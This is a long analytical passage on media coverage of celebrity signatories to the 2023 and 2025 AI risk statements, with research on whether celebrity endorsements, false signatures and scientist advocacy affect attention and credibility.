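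Elsewhere in 2025, reporters often used the celebrities to attract attention, then named the researchers ahead of them in the body of the article. AFP mentioned Harry in its opening line, then introduced Hinton, Russell and Bengio in its third paragraph and the couple and will.i.am in its fifth. Nolan's list of notable signatories starts with Hinton and puts the performers after the business leaders. Gizmodo also began with "top computer scientists" and included Wozniak among them. The Verge, however, listed Gordon-Levitt and will.i.am ahead of Hinton. The headlines therefore exaggerate how much prominence the scientists had lost, at least for people who read on.

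Computer scientists do not necessarily lead the discussion even when no celebrity is present. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined who wrote articles about AI in Sweden. Academics wrote many of the pieces on long-term risk, but they worked mostly in mathematics, economics or philosophy. Computer scientists were the largest group of academic authors overall, but none wrote a piece in that category.

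### Music, film and the jokes

Grimes and Gordon-Levitt each brought a statement to readers who had come to read about something else. Uproxx covered the 2023 statement as news about Grimes and credited the technology site Ars Technica for the other names. It quoted the one-sentence statement in full by its third paragraph, then quoted Hendrycks on the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb. Anyone who clicked because of Grimes got a fair account of the warning. Waite's account in Dazed was fuller and included Hinton's departure from Google, Altman's testimony to Congress and Hendrycks's remark about people coming out.

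TheWrap served its readers less well in 2025. Its story about Gordon-Levitt names no scientist who signed and never defines superintelligence, so his explanation of what the companies mean by the term, a fake friend or lover that makes "gajillions of dollars", goes unchallenged. The story also reports that he had made a video for The New York Times about Meta's chatbots, that he had accused Gavin Newsom of being too scared to sign an AI bill, and that Rachel McAdams would star in his next film. The two conditions appear only in the second-last paragraph, in his paraphrase, and the last paragraph quotes the preamble's list of dangers, which ends with extinction.

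The gain in audience is smaller than these stories suggest, because some of the same outlets would have covered the statements anyway. TheWrap reported the 2023 statement without a film star in its headline, and referred to Altman, Demis Hassabis and "other celebrities". Music Business Worldwide gave Grimes one six-word sentence in a long article about AI, and already had reasons to cover the subject, including a flood of machine-made songs on streaming services. Only the Uproxx story clearly depended on her. No readership figures seem to be public for any of these stories.

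Some outlets, however, ridiculed Grimes's inclusion. TNW listed Altman, Microsoft's chief technology officer "and, err, the musician Grimes". Level Man's *AI Leaders and Academics Decide, Way Too Late*, in the men's magazine Level, described a group of industry figures, researchers "and one celebrity", and added that the singer had signed "for some reason". DW, more neutral in tone, listed her last among the famous signatories. She was an oddity in 2023 because the organisers had recruited so few people like her and had not explained her presence. TheWrap was rare in explaining it, saying that the form accepted notable figures as well as AI scientists.

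By 2025 so many unexpected people had signed that writers joked about the combination rather than any one name. Gizmodo called the signatories a "ragtag group" and Harrison Dupré found them "staggeringly idiosyncratic". PC Gamer imagined a dinner party where Gordon-Levitt discussed the future over cocktails with the Pope's adviser on AI.

Most of this humour was affectionate or aimed at somebody else. Level mainly mocked the industry for taking decades to notice what *Terminator 2* and *I, Robot* had warned about. PC Gamer's writer thought Gordon-Levitt's comment "rather astute", told readers that they could sign too and urged the "motley band of dissenters" to keep going, though he doubted that the companies would listen. His article named no AI researchers and was illustrated with a film still of Ryan Gosling. TNW and Level both printed the 2023 statement in full, so a reader could smile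 at Grimes and still learn what she had signed. The harsher scepticism of 2023, such as Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, was directed at the companies.

### How long the attention lasted

Some signatories signed to attract press attention. Joe Kwon, one of the researchers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed about the 2023 pause letter, would have been happy for it to publicise the risks even if no pause followed. How long such publicity lasts is hard to measure, because nobody seems to have published weekly search figures for either statement.

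The signature counts for 2025 are a rough proxy for public interest. The Future of Life Institute's announced totals rose by about 5,500 a day between the evening of the launch and the end of October, but by only about 300 a day from then until June 2026. If the lower count on the statement's own website is correct, the slowdown was even sharper. Interest may have faded more slowly than signing did, since the keenest people sign first and can sign only once. Even so, most of the excitement seems to have passed within weeks. There are no comparable figures for the 2023 list because it was never open to everyone.

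*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news articles from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the 2023 statement. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract 47,731 descriptions of harm from about 16,000 articles and sorted the harms into six categories. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. Extinction could therefore dominate the front pages on the day a statement was launched and still be a minor theme in nearly three years of coverage. The sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls, which may affect the exact ranking.

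The language of AI reporting did change after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared coverage before and after the release, using software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes. Warnings took up a much larger share afterwards, and journalists referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without specifying them. The 2023 statement fits this trend because it did not explain what the risks were, as DW pointed out at the time. But the "after" period begins six months before the statement, so the comparison cannot isolate the statement's influence.

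The artists stayed in the news longer than the statements they had signed. Later in 2023, Stereogum mentioned Grimes's signature in a report on her appearance in front of a screen reading "Liberate AI", above a dance floor with posters reading "accelerate or die". In December 2025, Gordon-Levitt asked at a business conference why AI companies should not have to follow any laws, and Fortune (2025) built a story around his question about erotic content for eight-year-olds. Grimes was back in the music press in 2026 with a new album, and in Consequence's *Grimes Calls AI "Bigger Than Jesus"* she also called AI the most dangerous thing that would ever happen. Performers can raise the subject again whenever they have a record or film to promote, but the coverage may be about chatbots or children's safety instead of superintelligence, and it usually leaves out the scientists who signed beside them.

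Brief press attention limits what a list of signatories can achieve in politics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that the public broadly supports strong regulation of AI but ranks it low among its concerns. When an issue ranks low, elites and institutions determine policy more than voters do, and the technology lobby was the stronger side in Washington at the time. A day of headlines about a prince signing a statement does little to change that ranking unless something keeps public attention on AI.

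The 2023 sentence has lasted best as a survey question. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 American voters on its exact wording, and 70 per cent agreed. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports both results and used the same sentence to survey people at a public event at Harvard. Pollsters can reuse it because it is short enough for people to accept or reject without having heard of anyone who signed it.

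## Whether celebrity endorsement changes minds

Headlines about Prince Harry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt probably brought the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence extra readers, but those readers may not have changed their minds. A fan of Stephen Fry might notice his signature and soon forget it. She might come to believe that superintelligence is dangerous, yet oppose a prohibition because she expects other countries to ignore it. Or she might support a prohibition but never tell her political representative. Attention, belief, support for a policy and action are separate outcomes, and most studies of celebrity measure only one or two of them. Researchers have mostly studied celebrity influence in charity work, public health, advertising and elections, so applying their results to AI takes some judgement.

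### How much people notice

The British public seems to notice celebrity campaigners much less than charities hope. For *Signifying the public*, the development researchers Brockington and Henson surveyed 1,111 people in one poll and 1,999 in another, and held nine focus groups. According to *Celebrity promotion of charities 'is largely ineffective', says research* (2014), 66 per cent of respondents could not connect a celebrity with any of seven well-known organisations, including Oxfam, Amnesty International and the Red Cross. Most people in the focus groups supported a charity because of something in their own lives or families. Martin Scott of the University of East Anglia studied 108 people, almost half of whom kept diaries of their thoughts about poorer countries. Only 6 per cent of the diary entries concerned celebrities' humanitarian work, and nearly all of those came in the weeks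 before a big telethon.

Ipsos (2025) asked 1,100 British adults whether they had ever paid attention to a celebrity supporting a political cause, and 60 per cent said no. Another 13 per cent had paid attention when the cause was one they had no views on. This group matters most to campaigners on superintelligence, because many people have yet to form an opinion on the subject. Such figures depend on memory, though, and people may absorb a message but forget who delivered it.

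Brockington found that the people most interested in celebrity, generally young women, cared least about the stars' good causes, because they liked celebrity for not being worthy or political. Markham (2015), in *Celebrity advocacy and public engagement*, similarly warns that these people are among the least likely to take part in politics. This is discouraging for Team Human, which needs its creators' viewers to act as constituents. But people who watch a science channel for its explanations may differ from those who follow a film star's private life.

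People also overestimate one another's interest in celebrity. In Brockington's surveys, 74 per cent of respondents thought others paid more attention to celebrity than they did, and only 3 per cent thought others paid less. Brockington calls the first figure impossible, but it could be accurate if a few devoted fans pulled the average well above most people's level of attention. Even so, the gap between the two figures is hard to explain without some misjudgement.

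This mistake could help the organisers of a statement. Their common-knowledge argument depends on officials assuming that their colleagues have heard about a star's signature. Officials who overestimate other people's interest in stars may assume this, and speak up, when hardly any of their colleagues have heard. The effect would last only until the officials discovered this.

### The Indonesian vaccination experiment

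The best evidence on what a famous name adds to a message comes from a Twitter experiment in 2015 and 2016, reported in *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 37 Indonesian celebrities, including musicians, actors and television presenters, and nine organisations, with more than 11 million followers in total. Each let the researchers send up to 33 tweets or retweets about immunisation from their account. An app chose the messages at random from 550 that the Ministry of Health had approved, and the celebrities could not edit them.

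The researchers wanted to separate the effect of a celebrity's name from the effect of her large following. They relied on the fact that Twitter users at the time saw only who had written a tweet and who had passed it on to them. If a singer posts a message and a fan retweets it, the fan's friend sees the singer's name. If a student posts the same message, the singer retweets it and the fan passes it on, the friend sees only the names of the student and the fan. The message reaches the friend through one of the singer's followers both times, so a difference in how friends react should come from knowing that she was involved.

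Friends liked or retweeted a message 72 per cent more often when they could see that a celebrity had written it. Fans choose what to pass on, which could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers also made some participants' accounts retweet messages at random. The effect was at least as large for these random retweets, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Fans always knew that the celebrity was involved, whether she posted a message as her own or passed on a student's, but they liked or retweeted her own messages three times as often. The researchers also added a source to randomly chosen messages, usually a link or the account name of a health authority. Citing a source reduced retweets by 27 per cent, a result that was only just statistically significant. One possible explanation is that people share messages partly to show that they can recognise good information,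 which is harder to show when a visible source makes the quality obvious to everyone.

Likes and retweets measure attention and approval, not belief. To find out what people had learned, Alatas and colleagues interviewed 2,441 Twitter users by phone. A randomly chosen half of the celebrities tweeted before the interviews and the rest afterwards, so chance determined how many messages each person could have seen, given the celebrities they followed. The table gives the estimated effect of 15 extra messages over about a month.

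| Outcome | What it measures | Average | With 15 more messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the campaign's hashtag | Attention | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Knew that Indonesia makes its own vaccines | Belief | 57.5% | 60% |
| Knew three other facts about immunisation | Belief | – | No clear change |
| Reported recent immunisations among neighbours' children | Action by others | 35.6% | 40% |
| Had immunised their own child | Action | – | No clear change |

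None of the three increases reaches the usual 5 per cent level of significance, and Alatas and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive. The last row is inconclusive because so few respondents had a child under two that the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. There was also little room to change the most important belief, since 99 per cent of people interviewed beforehand already thought immunisation was important.

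### When an artist cites researchers

Judging by the Indonesian results, when artists relay researchers' warnings, fewer people may pass the message on if it names the researchers, even though naming them is a good answer to the objection that performers lack expertise.

Passing on someone else's words reduced likes and retweets much more than citing a source did. Suppose that fans like or retweet a student's message 100 times when a singer passes it on. By the experiment's estimates, they would do so about 300 times if she posted it as her own, and about 220 times if she also cited a source. The second estimate assumes that a citation reduces the response to her own messages as much as it does to other people's. An artist who explains the danger personally and names Yoshua Bengio as the source should therefore still get many more likes and retweets than one who reposts a statement without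 comment.

Signing the 2023 or 2025 statement is more like reposting a message than writing one, because the organisers wrote the text. The comparison is imperfect because the Indonesian celebrities were passing on tweets by unknown students, while Fry put his name beside Geoffrey Hinton's. Fans might be more willing to share a Nobel laureate's words than a student's. Hinton's name might also attract readers, unlike a link to a health ministry.

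A citation could also persuade people while discouraging sharing. The phone interviews did not compare messages with and without sources, so they don't show whether this happens. If a source cuts retweets by 27 per cent, from 100 to 73, each reader would have to be about 37 per cent more likely to believe the message for the campaign to persuade as many people in total, assuming every retweet reaches the same number of readers. An effect that large is possible for a claim as surprising as extinction, which most people would want some reason to believe.

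None of the celebrities had written their "own" messages. The ministry had approved every word, so the messages could sound personal without containing errors. The Future of Life Institute took a greater risk of error by letting signatories add comments in their own words, as Gordon-Levitt's loose account of superintelligence showed. Organisers could offer artists accurate sentences to post as their own, but this would mislead fans about who wrote them.

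### What advertising experiments suggest

Advertisers have tested celebrity endorsements for decades, mostly of products and usually by measuring the effect just after people have seen the advert. Across 46 experiments published by April 2016, with 10,357 participants, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large. Celebrities did improve people's attitudes to the thing advertised, by 0.24 standard deviations compared with having no endorser. They had no clear average effect on awareness or on what people intended to do. They were 0.44 standard deviations less effective than a quality seal or an award, and the results were too uncertain to show whether celebrities or experts were more effective.

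The effect varied widely around the average, and some of the differences favour the artists who signed the AI statements. Actors were more effective endorsers than musicians, and celebrities influenced attitudes more when people did not already know the thing endorsed. Many people are unfamiliar with superintelligence, so an actor might influence their opinion of it more than their opinion of a famous brand.

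Other differences suggest that celebrity signatures would be less persuasive. Celebrities who used or appeared with a product were more persuasive than those who openly recommended it, perhaps because an open recommendation puts people on their guard. The analysis counted a signature as an open recommendation, and it is hard to see how anyone could endorse a prohibition without openly recommending it. Celebrities were also more persuasive when they suited the product. An actor seems well suited to complain about digital replicas of actors but less suited to discuss the control of superintelligence, although Gordon-Levitt's work on a film about AI may make him a better fit.

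Online creators may be more effective than traditional stars. *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain, 2025) combined 135 experiments from 71 papers that compared influencers with other ways of endorsing a brand, and found significant effects on engagement and purchasing. That is mildly encouraging for Team Human, but trying a new shampoo takes much less effort than campaigning for an international treaty.

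### Oprah Winfrey and Barack Obama

The best-known estimate of a celebrity's effect on action concerns votes. In May 2007 the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey endorsed Barack Obama for the Democratic presidential nomination, the first time she had endorsed a candidate. Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, had no randomised experiment, so they used the 2005 circulation of her magazine in each of 2,610 counties as a measure of her popularity there. They compared it with Obama's share of the 2008 vote, adjusting for differences in race, income, education and many other factors.

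In states that held primary elections, Obama's share of the vote was 0.34 percentage points higher where the magazine's circulation was 10 per cent higher. Garthwaite and Moore calculated that the endorsement brought him about 1.0 million votes (95 per cent confidence interval 423,123 to 1,596,995), or about 3 per cent of the 33.4 million votes in their sample. He led Hillary Clinton by only 278,966 votes in that sample.

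The main risk in such a study is that Winfrey's readers already preferred candidates like Obama. Garthwaite and Moore checked for this and found that circulation did not predict the Democratic vote in Senate elections from 2002 to 2006, and that magazines with similar readers did not show the same pattern. They also found no link with Obama's vote in the 2004 Senate primary in Illinois, but that check is weak because Illinois alone showed no clear link in 2008 either. By the same method, they estimated that the endorsement brought out an extra 2.2 million voters, or about one in fifteen. That is suspiciously high for a single endorsement, and circulation may also have reflected something else about those counties.

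Even if the estimate is right, few of the AI signatories are likely to match it. Garthwaite and Moore regard it as a likely upper limit, because hardly any celebrity was as influential as Winfrey. When she chose Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* for her book club, sales rose from about 12,000 copies in the three months before to 643,000 in the three months after. The 2008 choice between Obama and Clinton was also unusually easy to influence. Garthwaite told Northwestern University in 2024 that the two had differed less in policy than in who they were. A prohibition on superintelligence is a policy with possible drawbacks, such as slower progress in medicine, and people can't judge whether to accept those drawbacks by how much they like a signatory such as Stephen Fry.

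The effect on more demanding actions was small. Garthwaite and Moore also examined donations of at least $200 in 299 of the largest counties. Obama gained roughly one more donor per county every two weeks where Winfrey's magazine was most popular than in the other counties.

In Pew Research Center's *Do Political Endorsements Matter?*, from 2007, nearly seven in ten Americans said that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement would not affect their vote, though 60 per cent expected it to help Obama. If Garthwaite and Moore are right, people predicted her effect on others better than her effect on themselves. In the British poll, by Ipsos, 55 per cent said that a celebrity's support for a cause they already favoured made no difference to their view of the cause, but 61 per cent thought better of the celebrity. When they opposed the cause, 58 per cent thought worse of the celebrity. Performers who sign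 a statement may therefore risk their own popularity without doing much for the cause.

### Influence on politicians

Celebrities have a more direct effect on people in power. An experienced campaigner told Brockington that taking a star along could get a charity a meeting with a senior politician instead of a junior member of staff. Another said that politicians "all love to meet celebrities". According to a summary of research in The Political Quarterly, this sort of influence depends on access to policymakers. The summary's examples are Bob Geldof, who says that he persuaded President Mitterrand to get French food into Sudan, and the actor Joanna Lumley, who confronted a Home Office minister about the rights of the Gurkhas. Signing an online statement doesn't in itself get anyone a meeting with a minister, though a celebrity's signature might help an organiser to ask for one.

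Politicians may also treat celebrity support as evidence of public opinion. Brockington cites Brendan Cox's investigation of development campaigns, based on more than 300 interviews, which found that stars were especially useful in short campaigns, where organizers wanted to "simulate mass public support" before they had built it. This is a particular problem for the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which makes public consent a condition of lifting its proposed prohibition. If politicians accept a few dozen famous names as evidence of public opinion, an AI company could hire its own celebrities and claim that the public had agreed.

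### The polls behind the campaigns

Both organisers have cited opinion polls, but neither poll shows that the signatories changed anyone's mind.

The Future of Life Institute published its poll on the same day as the 2025 statement, so respondents must have answered before the public announcement. Publicity about signatories such as Prince Harry therefore cannot explain why 64 per cent wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on safety. At most, the poll measures support before that publicity.

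Hardin's release gives the percentages without the wording of the questions or the number of respondents, and refers readers to the full results for details. The wording matters a great deal because few people would tell a pollster that a dangerous technology should go ahead before scientists think it is safe, but support for waiting might fall if the question mentioned that it could delay cures for disease or let another country get there first. The 64 per cent who wanted to wait and the 73 per cent who wanted robust regulation add up to more than 100 per cent, so many respondents presumably wanted both.

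Team Human claims that 68 per cent of voters back "a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence", and links to a September 2026 file, apparently by the American polling group Data for Progress. The claim covers two policies, and a voter could easily want a temporary pause on today's strongest models but not a ban on future ones, or the reverse. If the pollsters asked about both at once, such a voter could not have answered accurately. If they asked separately, one figure can describe both policies only if the results were nearly the same.

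The rise from 64 to 68 per cent does not show that a year of campaigning worked. The percentages are for different proposals, and Team Human's figure refers to voters while the institute's refers to Americans. Chance could also explain most of the gap, since the four-point difference would have a margin of error of about four points if each poll had interviewed 1,000 people chosen at random. Even a real rise could have other causes, including the AI companies' own calls for a slower pace that September.

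### How to test the signatories' effect

An experiment could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning adults to five groups and showing each group the 2025 statement with different names below it. All the names would belong to real signatories, so researchers would not need to deceive anyone.

| Group | Names under the statement |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
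| C | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Kate Bush |
| D | The three computer scientists and the three artists |
| E | The three computer scientists and the Nobel laureates Frank Wilczek, John Mather and Daron Acemoğlu |

Comparing C with A would show whether artists persuade people on their own, and comparing D with B would show what they add to a list of researchers. But D is also a longer list than B, and length alone might impress readers. Group E deals with that problem, because an organiser with room for three more names could see whether artists or Nobel laureates persuade more people. Further groups could see the names of Steve Bannon, Susan Rice or the Pope's adviser Paolo Benanti, who might persuade people whom neither actors nor scientists can reach.

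To measure belief, the researchers would then ask respondents to estimate the chance that people could control a superintelligence. To measure support, they would ask whether respondents supported the prohibition even if it delayed new medicines, which is a stricter test than a question that mentions no drawbacks. To measure action, they would offer to send a message to each respondent's representative and count how many people accepted. They would repeat the questions a month later, since an effect that disappears within days is of little use to a campaign.

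The experiment would need a large sample. If 64 per cent of group A supported the prohibition, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of five points, and about 8,900 for a rise of two points. A small study could easily find no difference even if the artists had a modest effect.

A survey that makes everyone read the statement cannot measure attention, which is the main thing organisers hope to get from famous people. A second experiment could let people choose what to read from a page of headlines. For half of them, the headline about the statement would name an actor, and for the other half a scientist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in every 1,000 choose the scientist's story and it persuades 4 per cent of them, while 150 choose the actor's story and it persuades 3 per cent. The actor's story would persuade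 four or five people and the scientist's four, even though a smaller share of the actor's readers were persuaded.

The same experiment could test whether naming an expert persuades enough readers to make up for those lost because fewer people share the story, a question the Indonesian study left open. Some readers of the actor's story would see him explain the danger in his own words, and others would see the same explanation with a reference to Bengio. The researchers could then record who shared the story and who believed it.

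## Whether mixed lists made the researchers less believable

Listing three artists below Geoffrey Hinton might add nothing to his warning, or it might weaken it. The five-group experiment could measure this by also asking readers how much they trust Hinton on the subject. Their answers would measure his source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. Stephen Fry's signature might change that rating even though it doesn't affect what Hinton knows.

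Mixed lists could hurt the researchers' credibility in three ways. Ordinary readers might take a warning less seriously because pop singers have signed it. Officials and other researchers might do so even if the public doesn't, because they have stricter ideas about what a serious scientific warning looks like. Signatories associated with a political party, such as Steve Bannon or Susan Rice, might put off people who dislike that party. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing any of these effects for an AI statement, so the evidence comes from critics' comments, false names on earlier lists, and experiments on related questions.

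### What the critics attacked

If the celebrity signatures had obviously damaged the October 2025 statement, its opponents had every reason to say so, but those whose replies thezvi collected argued about something else. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House earlier that year, objected mainly that the statement did not say how a ban would work. He thought that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, whatever the signatories wanted. Coordination would require an organisation powerful enough to stop everyone, which Ball thought was worse.

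Ball also disliked the clause that makes the prohibition temporary. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if the text had said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he could not see how existing research would continue under a ban that lasted until someone had shown superintelligence to be safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the organisers included the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

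Sriram Krishnan, then a White House AI adviser, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that refusing to build superintelligence is different from stopping AI, and that Ball and Krishnan had offered a false choice between a reckless race and a world body with unchecked power. He added that the loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, and that if they were right, any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI companies in that time.

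Stuart Russell's defence, in Hardin's release, was that adequate safety measures were not too much to ask for a technology that its own developers thought might cause extinction. This doesn't answer Ball's question, because someone would still have to decide which measures were adequate and enforce them in every country. Mowshowitz's position is easier to defend. Like Scott Alexander, he thought people could establish common knowledge first and agree on a workable policy later.

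In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, neither Ball nor Krishnan mentioned the actors and musicians. The big AI companies do not seem to have blamed them in public either. Journalists joked about the odd mixture of names, such as Fry and Bannon, but these jokes did not amount to arguments that Hinton is wrong.

This silence is only weak evidence that the artists did no harm. Ball and Krishnan already knew who Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were, so a singer's name was unlikely to change their opinion of either man. People who dismiss a statement as a publicity stunt because a film star signed it don't usually publish essays about it.

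### The marketing charge of 2023

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk had hardly any artists on it, and critics still questioned its signatories' motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz found the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque. The Center did not immediately reply when the newspaper asked who funded it. Kantrowitz speculated that the campaign might be connected with AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then gained a say in the rules legislators wrote. Two months before the article, the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had argued that giving apocalyptic warnings "serves your marketing strategy" if you are in Sam Altman's position.

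Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted a similar complaint from the journalist Natasha Lomas, who observed that the statement asked policymakers to reduce risks but did not call for a pause, while OpenAI was funding its own experiments in how the public might steer AI. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, called the statement "a 'look at me' by software people" and thought the real risks were global warming and nuclear weapons.

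An essay in Undark extended the suspicion from executives to scientists, arguing that AI scientists can more easily persuade people that their work is important if the public believes AI could end human existence. It also predicted that efforts to "mitigate" extinction would amount to vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would do little about lost jobs, inequality or environmental damage.

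Critics of the two statements differed most in what they said about the signatories. A dash in the table means that none of these critics raised the point.

| Target | 2023 Statement on AI Risk | 2025 Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The signatories | Executives and scientists gain from alarm about AI | Jokes about an odd mixture of people |
| The wording | It does not say what reducing the risk would involve | It does not say how a ban would work |
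| The organiser | Its funding is opaque | – |
| The policy | It neglects present harms and asks for no pause | It would need a world body with too much power, or would stop AI in general |

A list of experts therefore still drew suspicion. But the comparison can't show that artists made the 2025 list more believable, because too much else had changed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whom critics had accused of marketing, signed in 2023 but not in 2025. Their absence explains the change at least as well as the presence of artists such as Fry. The 2025 signatories also demanded something that would cost the companies a great deal of money, so it would have been strange to call the statement an advertisement.

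### False signatures

The list of signatories on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter lost credibility with specialists in March 2023 because it included people who had never signed. The institute had sent the letter to journalists under an embargo. According to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), someone shared the letter on social media too early, and people maliciously added names before the institute was ready to publish.

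Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the names of Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the embargo ended. Altman's was especially surprising because he appeared to be asking his own company to stop work. Anthony Aguirre of the institute replied that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. After the launch, Altman's name appeared again, along with the rapper Ja Rule's.

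Commenters under *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a discussion on LessWrong, also found an entry among the signatures for Xi Jinping of the "Poeple's Republic of China". Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported that the list included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said publicly that he did not support the letter. The institute deleted his name, but he already knew about it, and one commenter thought that most of the damage to the letter's reputation was done.

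Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that some of the names shocked them. They "didn't trust any of it" because the list was "basically impossible to vet". The false signatures made them doubt genuine ones. Bengio's signature was genuine, but Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had to vouch for it. The institute stopped displaying new names while its staff caught up, and a staff member now reviews every entry before publication.

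Only one of these false names, Ja Rule, belonged to an entertainer. The forged signature of LeCun, a computer scientist who rejected the letter, was more misleading because readers would have counted it as evidence.

A pop star's name caused embarrassment over a 1998 petition urging the United States to reject the Kyoto agreement on greenhouse gases. Arthur Robinson, a chemist in Oregon, circulated the petition by post. It had 15,000 signatures, and opponents of the agreement presented it as proof that thousands of scientists rejected warnings about the climate. The Seattle Times' *Jokers Add Fake Names To Warming Petition* (1998) reported that the list contained "Dr. Geri Halliwell", the name of one of the Spice Girls, on a form that listed a degree in microbiology and an address in Boston.

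Environmental groups also questioned dozens of other entries, including a Perry S. Mason, a Michael J. Fox and a John C. Grisham. Some could have been ordinary people with famous names. Robinson agreed that Halliwell's signature was fake and blamed pranksters. He admitted making little attempt to check credentials, and said that with thousands of signatures there was "no way of filtering out a fake".

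According to a 2005 paper by the researcher Myanna Lahsen, quoted in Snopes' *30000 scientists reject climate change*, critics planted Halliwell's name, along with those of *Star Wars* characters, to show that nobody could verify whether the signatories existed, let alone whether they were experts. Somebody added "Dr." to Halliwell's name to make the point about expertise. She was a good choice because newspaper readers knew she was not a scientist, whereas probably nobody would have noticed an invented chemist called Smith.

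Geri Halliwell's false signature discredited the Oregon Petition because Robinson's supporters had presented it as a list of scientists. Grimes did sign the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, and the Center for AI Safety described her as a musician, so her name did not make the count of scientists less accurate. Celebrities' signatures are also easier to check than most people's, because celebrities have agents and public accounts, and one who did not sign can tell millions of people within minutes.

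### What readers think of scientists who take a stand

Signing a list with celebrities is also a form of advocacy, and scientists have long worried that advocacy reduces public trust in them. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in the summer of 2014 with 1,235 American adults, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. Each person read a short biography of an invented climate expert, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* explains that the researchers wrote six versions of the post, ranging from a report of recent findings to a demand for a specific policy.

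Wilson was about as credible when he called for action on climate change, or for limits on emissions from coal power stations, as when he described the evidence. His credibility suffered only when he argued for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists in general did not noticeably change. One of Kotcher's co-authors concluded in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that scientists need to take more care when they promote specific, unpopular policies.

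This is mildly reassuring for Hinton and Bengio. They asked for a specific policy in 2025, but most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll agreed that superintelligence should wait, so the demand is more like limits on coal emissions than new nuclear power stations. However, Kotcher's study had no celebrities, and Wilson spoke alone. The study could also have missed a small effect, because six equal groups would have had about 206 people each, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, welcomed the study in a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), but warned scientists not to treat it as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

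More recent experiments did find a loss of credibility, at least for activists. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) asked 491 Americans to read about two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other gave public lectures and spoke to the media. Readers rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the lecturer's at 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Readers agreed about equally with the two scientists' messages.

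The loss of credibility was much larger when the activism was more disruptive. In a second experiment, with 636 people, one scientist had helped to block a railway line and been arrested, while the other taught and organised lectures. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers' confidence in the findings was 6.71 for the activist and 8.15 for the other scientist. Their trust in other scientists in the same field also fell, by 0.25 standard deviations. Each participant compared an activist with a non-activist, which may have made the contrast more noticeable than it would be in a newspaper.

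Signing an online statement is more like writing to a politician than blocking a railway, so any loss of credibility for the AI researchers is probably near the small end of this range. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, studied how 2,856 Americans responded to protests against oil and gas drilling. As Thürmer and colleagues summarise the results, a scientist who joined a protest was no less credible than one who only endorsed it. We can't tell from this whether endorsing the protest had already made the scientist less credible, because the study included no scientist who did neither.

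### Whether weak names dilute strong ones

Research on the dilution effect is more directly relevant to mixed lists. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes the general finding that people with strong evidence for something become less confident of it when they are also given weak or worthless evidence. They seem to average the evidence when they should add it up.

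In 1975, James Shanteau gave one of the earliest demonstrations. He told participants about two boxes of beads, one with 70 per cent white beads and 30 per cent red, and the other with the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each one back, and participants estimated the probability that it was the mostly white box. Each white bead multiplies the odds that it is by 7/3 and each red bead multiplies them by 3/7, so drawing one of each should leave the estimate unchanged.

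| Beads so far | Participants' average estimate | Correct answer, if both boxes were equally likely at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 69.3% | 84.5% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 64.0% | 84.5% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 60.6% | 84.5% |

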